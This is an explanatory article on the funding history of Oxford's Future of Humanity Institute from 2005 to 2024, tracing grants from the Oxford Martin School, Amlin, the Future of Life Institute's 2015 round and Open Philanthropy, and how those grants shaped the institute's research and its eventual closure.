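# Who paid for Oxford's research on AI risk

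## Who paid for the Future of Humanity Institute in its first ten years?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including AI risk. This is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. FHI was the centre of Oxford's work on the subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though its staff also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. Nearly all of its money came from outside the university.

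AI was a small part of the original plan. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) set out four programmes on its launch page: global catastrophic risks, improving human capacities, the ethics of doing so, and the effects of future technologies. The last programme mentioned AI as one example, alongside molecular manufacturing. That changed around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks (threats that could wipe out humanity or ruin its long-term potential), and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. So for roughly half of FHI's first decade, its funders were mostly paying for work on other subjects.

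Being part of Oxford did not come with a budget for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Dewey (2014) explained this to potential donors in *The Future of Humanity Institute Could Make Use of Your Money*, because many of them assumed that such an old university would fund its own institutes. FHI was also poorly placed to win ordinary research grants. Sandberg (2024), in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that academic funders wanted prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, warns that his account is partial, but it is the fullest record of the institute's funding.

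### James Martin and the first grant

James Martin was an information-technology entrepreneur who had written more than a hundred books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, that Martin meant to fund research on the future, and took his case to the university's development office. In FHI lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over, but Bostrom told Ough there was no single turning point.

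In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Oxford used it to set up the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), an interdisciplinary body with several research institutes, including FHI. FHI's first grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. With later extensions, it came to £1.3 million, under 2% of the gift.

The terms of Martin's funding mattered more than its size. A project grant pays for one agreed piece of work, usually with promised outputs, and covers little beyond the salaries of the people who produce them. Martin's money was close to unrestricted funding, which the recipient may spend as it chooses. The School did expect its institutes to show what practical difference their research could make, but it asked FHI to look ahead for long-term, overarching issues, which Bostrom wanted to do anyway.

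FHI also had an accounting reason to prefer donors. Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at FHI, interviewed its academic manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, about its finances. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) puts a year of one researcher's time at about £55,000 for salary, pension, rent and bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, workshops and a share of the administration. Oxford charged public research councils a fuller rate, which made the same year considerably more expensive, but FHI could usually get that rate waived for posts funded by philanthropists.

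### The sums

Sandberg lists FHI's main income up to 2016 in a footnote. The shares in the last column follow from his figures.

| Funder | Years | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, grant to FHI | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 30% |
| Martin School, Future of Technology grant | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 27% |
| One private donor, alongside that grant | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | 5% |
| Amlin, an insurer and reinsurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 21% |
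| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |

Together these make £4.385 million. Sandberg sums up the funding from 2005 to 2016 as 60% Martin School, 20% Amlin and 20% private donors. By his own figures, the shares are 57% for the School, just over 20% for Amlin and about 22% for private donors, which fits his summary if he rounded to the nearest 10%. He doesn't make clear whether the £760,000 already includes the £225,000. If it does, the total is £4.16 million and the School's share is almost exactly 60%.

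Those five sums account for the whole 100%, so they leave out FHI's other income. The European Union paid for ENHANCE, a project on the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg describes the project but gives no amount. A grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, paid for the philosopher Toby Ord and part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time to work on population ethics. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's grant round on AI safety, and the European Research Council awarded Bostrom's group €2 million to study decisions under deep uncertainty.

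Each of the 2015 awards was worth more than £1 million. Adding both to the total, at that year's exchange rates, lowers the Martin School's share to a little over a third. It is reasonable to leave them out, because FHI could have spent little of either by the start of 2016, but that reason doesn't apply to ENHANCE. The 60% is best read as the School's share of what the main backers gave before the 2015 awards, not of everything FHI received.

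These figures are also all grant totals, so they are a poor guide to what FHI spent in a given year. Beckstead puts its spending at about £700,000 in the year to April 2014, which supported nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator.

### Did the Martin School stop paying in 2012 or in 2015?

The Oxford Martin School has published two different end dates for its funding of the institute. Its profile, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, but its later news item, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), states that the funding continued until 2015.

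Both are right, because the School made two grants to what was in practice one group. The grant to FHI by name ended in 2012. By then the School was also funding the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed from the same offices and which Beckstead counts as FHI. Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* lists that grant as running from 2011 to 2015.

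Sandberg's dates for the programme money, 2012 to 2014, differ slightly from the School's, which fit FHI's budget better. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that more than 80% of the £700,000 budget came from two large projects, one lasting until August 2015 and the other until April 2016. The April date suits the three-year Amlin contract, which provided £300,000 a year. If the programme's £1.2 million was spread over four years, it added £300,000 a year, and the two projects together made up about 86% of the budget. Over three years, they would have covered the entire £700,000, leaving nothing for the private donors to pay. Real spending is never that even, but four years fits better.

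The programme grant was probably the decade's most important funding for research on AI risk. In 2014 it was paying Bostrom's salary and FHI's core costs. The School lists *Superintelligence*, the book that made AI risk a public subject, among the programme's results, along with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known study of which jobs computers could take over. The grant was for general research on technology and had not been set up to fund AI safety.

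### What the search for grants did to the research

In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg remembers strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, and some work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". FHI also had to satisfy outsiders when hiring, because members of other faculties sat on the appointment panels. Output was still high, with 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg allows that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the mission. He also reprints an online comment from those years with FHI's side of the argument, which was that the institute lacked enough private money and had to chase academic funds, and that this scattered its research.

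That comment was an appeal to private donors to replace the grants, so it needs checking against what FHI did. ENHANCE, its first major project, is weak evidence for the complaint because the EU was paying for work FHI had already said it wanted to do. Two of the four programmes on FHI's launch page concerned human enhancement. The team still had to deliver what it had promised the EU, and Sandberg says it used the project partly as cover for the questions it cared about more.

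The insurer Amlin is a much clearer case. Insurers use models to estimate what a hurricane or an earthquake might cost them, and many firms rely on the same few models. If a shared model has a flaw, they all misjudge the risk in the same direction, and a single bad year could bring down a large part of the market. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced a three-year project on this danger, with three full-time researchers and a project leader under Bostrom's direction. If FHI filled those posts as planned, a third of its researchers in 2014 were working on insurance.

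The main product was a white paper on the risks of shared models. According to Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), 30 academics and people from the industry wrote it, and it included a scorecard that firms and regulators could use to measure how much risk their models added. The work was serious, but far from anything FHI's staff had been hired to do. MS Amlin's *Computer models* reports that Sandberg, one of the contributors, had known nothing about insurance until a couple of years before. Sandberg says the research was useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it on to another Oxford institute.

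In late 2013 a donor remarked, in an online discussion of where to give, that FHI had to work with an insurance company to stay afloat. A member of FHI's staff conceded most of this. He replied that one grant had ended, an application for its successor had failed, and FHI depended heavily on the insurance money to keep key researchers. But he thought the project was worth having anyway. He argued that it brought in money no other group working on existential risk could have got, so it didn't take funding from them. Some staff time went to insurance, but he said FHI still did more research on existential risk in total than it could have done without the contract. He also thought that good work on a respectable subject would lend some credibility to FHI's stranger subjects.

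The first argument is hard to fault, since Amlin was not going to give £0.9 million to some other AI-risk group. The claim about total research is also plausible, but it relies on an easy comparison, with an FHI that had lost staff for lack of money. If FHI had received the same £0.9 million without conditions, its researchers could have spent more time on other work. The insurance project's defender effectively acknowledged this when he described how some colleagues had to spend time on work that suited a funder.

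The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had few private donors in its first ten years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which draws on FHI's own reports, lists the Bright Horizons Foundation and three unnamed philanthropists for 2008–2009 and about ten donations from individuals for 2008–2010. *Thanks* (FHI, October 2014) acknowledges a contribution from a company called Investling Group but doesn't give an amount. The most important donor for AI risk was the technology investor Alexander Tamas. FHI named an initiative on AI safety after him, and he paid for Dewey's fellowship until the summer of 2015. He may also be the unnamed source of Sandberg's £225,000, but this is a guess based on the years roughly matching.

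At £77,000 for a researcher's year, the £760,000 from other individuals would have paid for about one researcher at a time over the decade. Such money could still make a large difference to a single researcher. When Beckstead asked how far FHI's researchers could work on what they thought most important, he was told that Dewey and Bostrom could do so almost entirely, while the others were under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders. Both men were working on AI in 2014. Tamas's money paid for Dewey and the Martin School's paid for Bostrom, so an institution could evidently leave a researcher as free as a rich individual could, if it attached few enough conditions.

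The rest of the institute relied on one grant after another. It held about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, having recently drained its reserves to keep two researchers on between grants. About eighteen months before the interview, it had advertised one post and found four people it wanted to hire, but could afford only one. In April 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* came out, it had no guaranteed grant income beyond April 2016, and nobody had yet agreed to take over Bostrom's salary when the Martin School's money ended.

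## What did the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant pay for, and whose money was it?

The next large grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young US non-profit staffed by volunteers, gathered AI researchers there to discuss where the technology was heading, and FHI took part. An open letter that month called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, responded by pledging $10 million.

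The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a call for proposals on 22 January 2015, offering about $6 million of Musk's $10 million pledge. It kept the other $4 million for later work on whichever areas proved most promising. FLI announced the results on 1 July in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The 37 winning projects were to receive about $7 million between them. The $11 million in the title is Musk's whole pledge plus about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had recently made AI risk one of its priorities.

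### The rules of the round

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered two kinds of grant. A "project" grant gave a small group roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. A "center" grant gave $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up a research centre, which could span several universities and pass money on to them. FLI wanted centres only for AI policy, including forecasting. It expected about half the money to go to computer science and about a fifth to policy.

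FLI chose the winners, and the money went to them through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The fund's adviser recommends grants and the charity makes them, which is why FLI's lists give an "amount recommended" for each project.

Universities usually add a charge for buildings and administration to the cost of research, and FLI capped this charge at 15%. FLI told finalists that $250,000 on these terms would buy as much research as a much larger US federal grant. Some applicants were unsure whether they had to negotiate the cap with their universities. FHI was in a better position than most, since Oxford already tended to waive its fuller rate when the funder was a philanthropist.

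The most awkward rule required FLI to spread Musk's $6 million evenly over three years, at $2 million a year (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). A three-year project costing $300,000 drew $100,000 from each year's money, but a one-year project costing the same took all $300,000 from the first year's. If the panel chose many short projects, the first year's money would run out while some of the money for later years remained unallocated.

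The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reported that March that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million, some 17 times what Musk's money could cover. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals and urged them to keep their budgets low, saying a $100,000 project stood a much better chance than a $250,000 one. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy, suspected that this pressure had driven away some strong groups and left deep learning, already central to AI research, under-represented. An expert panel made the final choices in late June.

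### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

Open Philanthropy had followed the round from the start and could add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million was too little. In May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and at the June meeting it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The award was made in August 2015, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*.

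GiveWell had another reason to contribute besides funding the extra projects. FLI had issued the first formal call for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and GiveWell worried that able researchers might lose interest in the subject if FLI turned them down. The new money also had no yearly limit, so it could pay for short projects that didn't fit well with Musk's funding. Lempel helped rework about ten budgets, stretching some shorter projects over three years.

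A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed what its contribution had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before it stepped in. Six of those eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent. Open Philanthropy also found that, because the money was paid yearly, FLI had to issue most multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan posts and get their universities to approve them.

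### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The round's largest grant was $1.5 million, the most that FLI's rules allowed for a centre. FLI recommended it to Nick Bostrom for the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford–Cambridge project. The other 36 projects averaged about $158,000 each, if the pool was Musk's $6 million plus Open Philanthropy's contribution.

The centre was meant to work out policies that governments and companies could adopt before AI exceeded human abilities in most fields. Its proposal, reprinted in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), cited nuclear fission as a warning, because policy on fission had often come after the technology was already in use. The applicants argued that the work had to start well before anyone could build AI that capable, because safety strategies might take decades to put in place.

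The £1 million grant that Oxford announced was the same $1.5 million, which was worth about £960,000 at the exchange rate of early July 2015. FHI had put the full cost of a researcher at £77,000 a year, so the grant would have paid for about twelve researcher-years, or four people for three years, across the two universities.

FHI began hiring that winter. It advertised four research posts, and the NZ Herald reported that three were for research fellows to create the new centre. Two appointments are on record. FHI announced in *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* that Miles Brundage and Jan Leike had joined for the centre. Brundage worked on policy and built a mathematical model of openness in AI development. Leike, a machine-learning researcher, soon left for DeepMind but stayed on as an FHI research associate, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*.

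The centre's early output is harder to identify. Kumar lists three papers from April 2016. Bostrom examined what might happen if AI developers shared more of their work, including the effect on races between them. Toby Ord drafted a study of lessons from the atomic bomb project. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind described a way to interrupt an AI system repeatedly during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

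Bostrom, Ord and Armstrong had all worked at FHI before the grant, and other donors could also claim credit for some of the results. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the interruption paper to Bostrom's grant, but FHI listed Armstrong as a fellow of the initiative that Alexander Tamas had funded. The list is therefore better evidence of what the centre worked on than of what the $1.5 million made possible.

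A research group on the global politics of AI may have mattered more than any of the papers. Carrick Flynn of FHI and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, set it up in 2016. Dafoe moved to FHI the next year to start its Governance of AI Program, which later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to Kumar's profile, which FLI extended in or after 2018, this was the main research programme to have grown out of the centre.

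Cambridge's part in the grant is the least clear. Its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was FHI's partner. The two ran a four-day workshop on policies for responsible AI development in 2016 and planned another, on malicious uses of AI, for February 2017. Both recorded appointments were at FHI. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the money as going to the two institutes "together" and gives no split, and neither do Oxford's announcements.

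FLI paid out its awards slowly. Its accounts show that it spent $2.6 million in total in 2016, 84% of it on AI research projects. That is about $2.2 million, less than a third of the $7.1 million it had awarded, and most of it went on first instalments. The accounts don't cover how much the recipients had spent by then.

### How FHI's share came to $1.8 million

Sandberg puts the total won by FHI researchers in the round at $1.8 million, more than the centre's grant. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that three other Oxford projects also won money, two of them at FHI, which explains the difference. Kumar's profiles *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* and *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (all 2016) give the amounts.

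| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, FHI | Strategic AI Research Centre, with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Owain Evans, FHI | Learning human values from behaviour | $227,212 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism | Which AI safety work to fund first | $119,670 |
| Michael Wooldridge, computer science | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |

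The first three grants add up to $1,846,882, which matches Sandberg's figure. FHI itself received at most that much, because the total includes whatever part of the centre's grant went to Cambridge, and Cotton-Barratt's grant may have gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity where he was director of research. With Wooldridge's project, the grants led from Oxford came to just under $2 million, or about 27% of the pool.

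### Was it Musk's money?

The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names only Musk in its headline, but its text also credits Open Philanthropy, as do the notices from the Martin School and Cambridge. Wooldridge's team thanked only Musk for its grant from the same round.

Shead (2015), in a press report in *Future of Life*, can't have been right that Musk's $10 million would fund the 37 projects and that Open Philanthropy was providing a further $1.5 million for the centre. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the whole round. Even if all of it had gone to the centre, it would have covered only 79% of the centre's grant. The 37 projects also already included the centre.

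FLI's announcement doesn't assign either donor's money to particular projects. As an illustration, the centre's $1.5 million grant can be divided in proportion to what each donor put in. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the $7,186,000 pool, or about 16.5%, so its share of the grant would be about $250,000 and Musk's about $1.25 million. The size of the pool is a little uncertain, because the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total awarded as $6.5 million, without explaining the difference. With that total, Open Philanthropy's share would be nearer $275,000.

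Without Open Philanthropy, Musk's money would probably still have paid for the centre, though perhaps with a smaller budget. Open Philanthropy's money paid for about eight projects that had been below the funding line. The centre alone cost more than that entire contribution, so it was probably above the line already. Open Philanthropy accepted that the round would have gone ahead without it. "Musk-funded" fairly describes where most of the money came from, provided it isn't taken to mean all of the money or a grant of $10 million.

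### The other large awards of 2015

The European Research Council, which funds basic research with European Union money, was one of two European funders that also made large awards that year. It gave Bostrom's group €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution. The precautionary principle advises against a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. The project looked for better guidance for cases where nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes, which include AI, but the award was not specifically for AI.

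In December the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Oxford was one of four partners, with Cambridge, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, though the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) could give the impression that Oxford had won the money.

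FHI wrote in its review for 2016 that it had won "part of" the Leverhulme grant, but didn't give the amount. An equal split would have given Oxford a quarter, or £2.5 million. FHI's new pledges from all sources in 2016 came to £1.4 million, so if it counted its Leverhulme money in that year, its share was well below a quarter.

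## How much did Open Philanthropy give, why, and what became of the money?

Open Philanthropy put about $1.2 million into the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round and began to fund FHI directly the next year. It lists eight awards to FHI. The table also includes a ninth, which Open Philanthropy gave to the university for Allan Dafoe's research at FHI on the global politics of AI.

| Date | Purpose | Committed | In pounds, where published |
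|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Biosecurity post for Piers Millett | $115,652 | £88,922 |
| March 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 | £1,620,452 |
| July 2018 | AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 | up to £13,428,434, not all of it committed |
| About 2018 | Dafoe's research | $429,770 | £323,646 |
| Between 2018 and 2020 | New doctoral positions | $939,263 | |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 | £1,298,023 |
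| 2021 | Early-career programmes, two years | $3,121,861 | |
| August 2021 | Survey of economists | $30,000 | |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 | |
| **Total** | | **$20,869,005** | |

Open Philanthropy committed a total worth roughly £16 million at the exchange rates of those years, more than three times what FHI's main backers had given in its first decade. The total does not show how much FHI spent.

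The awards hardly overlap. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) describes the 2016 grant as "conceptually" part of the larger one that followed. But FHI planned to put all of the 2017 money into reserves and new junior staff, so that sum probably doesn't include Millett's £88,922. If it does, the total falls by about 0.5%.

Including two related grants could bring the total to about $22.1 million. In February 2020 the university received $776,271 for a new office for effective altruism organisations, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. That year, Open Philanthropy also gave GovAI, then part of FHI, $450,000 for visiting researchers. The money went through a US non-profit, the Berkeley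 Existential Risk Initiative.

Only part of this was AI-risk funding. Open Philanthropy filed just the 2017 grant and the Dafoe gift, together $2.4 million, under AI. The 2018 award, nearly three-fifths of the total, covered AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's word for research on what most affects humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not say how much was for each.

### The case for the 2017 grant

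In early 2017 FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year. Most of its income came from academic grants, which arrive in large, unpredictable amounts, and it had about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), £1 million of the new grant would raise those reserves to £1.327 million, and the other £620,000 would pay for junior staff.

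A reserve worth just over a year's spending would let FHI offer someone a job without first waiting to hear about a grant, and keep researchers on between grants. FHI had drained its reserves covering such gaps a few years earlier.

Nick Beckstead, a former research fellow at FHI, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. His case relied heavily on Bostrom, whom he considered a particularly original thinker on AI and catastrophic risk. He thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He was also impressed by the breadth of FHI's other researchers and by how closely their values matched those of effective altruism. FHI's technical safety research with Google DeepMind connected it to a leading AI developer. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a similar record on the strategic questions.

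Open Philanthropy's published reservations partly weaken this. Bostrom's own work already had funding, and he gave junior researchers little guidance, so a larger budget might add much less than FHI's record suggested. Open Philanthropy thought more supervision might help the junior researchers choose better projects or carry them out better. It also noted that FHI had little policy experience. FHI's skills in machine learning and biotechnology were somewhat limited too, which could damage its credibility or lead it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy expected recent hires, including Millett, to help with this.

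FHI had to hire through the Faculty of Philosophy, which turned out to be the most important constraint, but none of the reservations concerned the Faculty.

Open Philanthropy never again explained its support for FHI at such length. It published only a short description of the 2018 award, which was six times as large. A committee set the amounts for the doctoral positions and the early-career programmes by combining its members' judgements. For these grants, Open Philanthropy referred readers to the pros and cons in its earlier write-ups.

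### The £13.3 million award

In 2018 the University of Oxford announced a donation to FHI of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Only £6 million was committed up front, and the rest depended on FHI hiring people.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* puts the maximum slightly higher, at £13,428,434 over three years. It lists the amount committed as $12,250,810, last updated in January 2021. That was worth between £9 million and £10 million, depending on when Open Philanthropy converted each instalment. Open Philanthropy apparently never made a firm commitment to give the remaining £4 million or so, about 30% of the maximum.

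Spread evenly, the maximum came to about £4.5 million a year, and the up-front £6 million alone came to £2 million a year. FHI had recently been spending £1 million a year. Most of the money was for people. The largest parts would set up the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at FHI under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and would attract and keep staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The money would also fully fund up to eight graduate students.

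FHI grew quickly, reaching about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Sandberg recalls people squeezing desks into every available space at the time. At the 2014 cost of £77,000 a year per researcher, 40 people would have cost about £3.1 million a year. Costs had risen by then, but FHI also had other funders, including the European Research Council. So even at its largest, FHI was probably spending the award well below the maximum rate.

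### Why so much of it stayed unspent

Sandberg writes that "a large part" of the 2018 grant was never spent. He blames the faculty's limited capacity for hiring, and then the freezes it imposed. He doesn't give a figure, and it isn't clear which money he means. The £4 million that Open Philanthropy never committed could account for the "large part" on its own. FHI may also have left some of the committed money unspent, but neither Sandberg nor Open Philanthropy reports how much, or whether any was returned.

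The freeze can't explain most of the gap. Sandberg says it began in 2020, and Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, says it began late that year. By then the three-year award had less than a year left. If FHI had been hiring at the planned pace since 2018, Open Philanthropy would already have committed most of the money.

The slow hiring before the freeze was therefore probably the larger cause. Senior researchers from outside philosophy were nearly impossible to appoint, according to Sandberg, and the award was largely for AI and biosecurity. Even simple payments took a lot of work. FHI's administrators had a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

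The freeze then stopped FHI from using the money it was still receiving. In May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended about £1.3 million for hiring future scholars, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. A few months later, FHI could not take on any new scholars.

FHI also faced a freeze on fundraising, but neither freeze was total. Ough reports that FHI could sometimes negotiate exceptions on hiring. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million for the early-career programmes, paid through the university, which a complete ban on new money would have prevented. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* records that the $400,000 for administration that November went through a charity instead, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. The faculty didn't control the charity, so this may have been a way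 around the restrictions, though Open Philanthropy didn't give that as its reason.

At least one proposed grant did not go ahead. Jan Kulveit of FHI had led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder was willing to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

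FHI then lost the people the 2018 award was supposed to support. GovAI, by then its largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised how he delegated and communicated with staff, and wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Open Philanthropy had similar concerns about supervision in 2017, but the damage now extended to the institute's standing in Oxford.

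By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

### The university's side

Sandberg's account gives FHI's side, and the university has never published one in similar detail. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research, had decided to close FHI after such a review, and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to be interviewed. In another statement, to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Oxford called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. A commenter reproduced that statement under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*.

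Bostrom gave the most specific explanation. He told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. That reason resembles Sandberg's own complaint about the faculty's limited capacity. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

The two sides differ on why the faculty didn't find a way to cope. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes were meant to throttle FHI. But some people who knew the institute well put much of the blame on FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former academic manager, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its offences were mostly small. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system, and the faculty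 once paid monthly charges for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel.

Ough also points to the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same faculty working on big-picture questions. It outlasted FHI, and its work looked more like ordinary academic research. This makes it less likely that the faculty simply objected to the subject or the source of the money. A clash over how FHI worked fits the evidence better, although personal hostility remains possible.

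Although Open Philanthropy was FHI's largest donor, it had little influence over any of this. FHI asked it to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the approach was badly received. Open Philanthropy also funds *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's article, but he reports plenty that reflects poorly on FHI.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had sent in 1996 became public. He apologised and repudiated it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom later asked whether the email had contributed to the closure, and the university said it had not. The timing partly supports that answer, since the freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced. In the comments on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone consulted in an earlier review of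 FHI's place in Oxford described relations as "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. Another commenter sympathised with Oxford, arguing that some of FHI's later work was closer to activism than to research.

### Is long-term money worth more than big money?

Sandberg's lesson for funders is that long-term money with fewer limits on topic is "more valuable than big funding". Research on unfashionable questions takes years to produce useful results.

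FHI's early history supports him. The Martin School's fairly unrestricted funding helped produce *Superintelligence*, while the Amlin contract moved researchers to work on insurance. The 2017 grant also followed this principle, since most of it went into a reserve that FHI could use as it chose.

The 2018 award is harder to use as evidence. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's funding as unrestricted, but this award was for particular programmes, lasted three years and depended partly on hiring. A smaller sum spread over ten years might have suited an institute that could only recruit slowly. The freeze in 2020 would still have been a problem, because FHI didn't control its own hiring and could not have used a reserve to pay people the faculty refused to appoint. Sandberg's advice works for an institute that does have that control.

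He also admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it misjudged how its messages would come across. These mistakes may have harmed FHI more than any condition attached to its grants.

### What the same funder paid for next

In March 2025, less than a year after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended another grant to Oxford. It was for £4,251,555 over four years, to fund a new programme at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. The programme will support postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics doing technical work that can help govern AI. Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, leads the initiative with Michael Osborne, the machine-learning researcher who worked on the study of jobs and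 automation.

The grant comes to about £1.06 million a year, roughly what all of FHI was spending in 2017. It runs a year longer than the 2018 award and went to the Martin School, FHI's first backer, rather than to the Faculty of Philosophy.

A smaller award went to the university's Blavatnik School of Government. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — AI Cybersecurity Project* gives the amount as $264,666 over two years, for work on protecting advanced AI systems from theft. According to the school, Trager leads the project with Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

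Open Philanthropy also lists $622,167 for replicating research on large language models. By November 2025, its grants to Oxford outside FHI came to about $17.8 million, but more than half of that was for medical research, mostly on malaria, so the total doesn't show how much it spent on AI. The Martin School grant was the newest on the list at that time.

GovAI has received much more since it left the university. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to it between 2020 and February 2025, worth $13 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million. That brings the total to $15.8 million, including the $450,000 from GovAI's time at FHI. The total may be higher, because the June notice also mentions support in May 2025 that is not on Open Philanthropy's list. Over 60% of the $15.8 million came in the nine months from October 2024.

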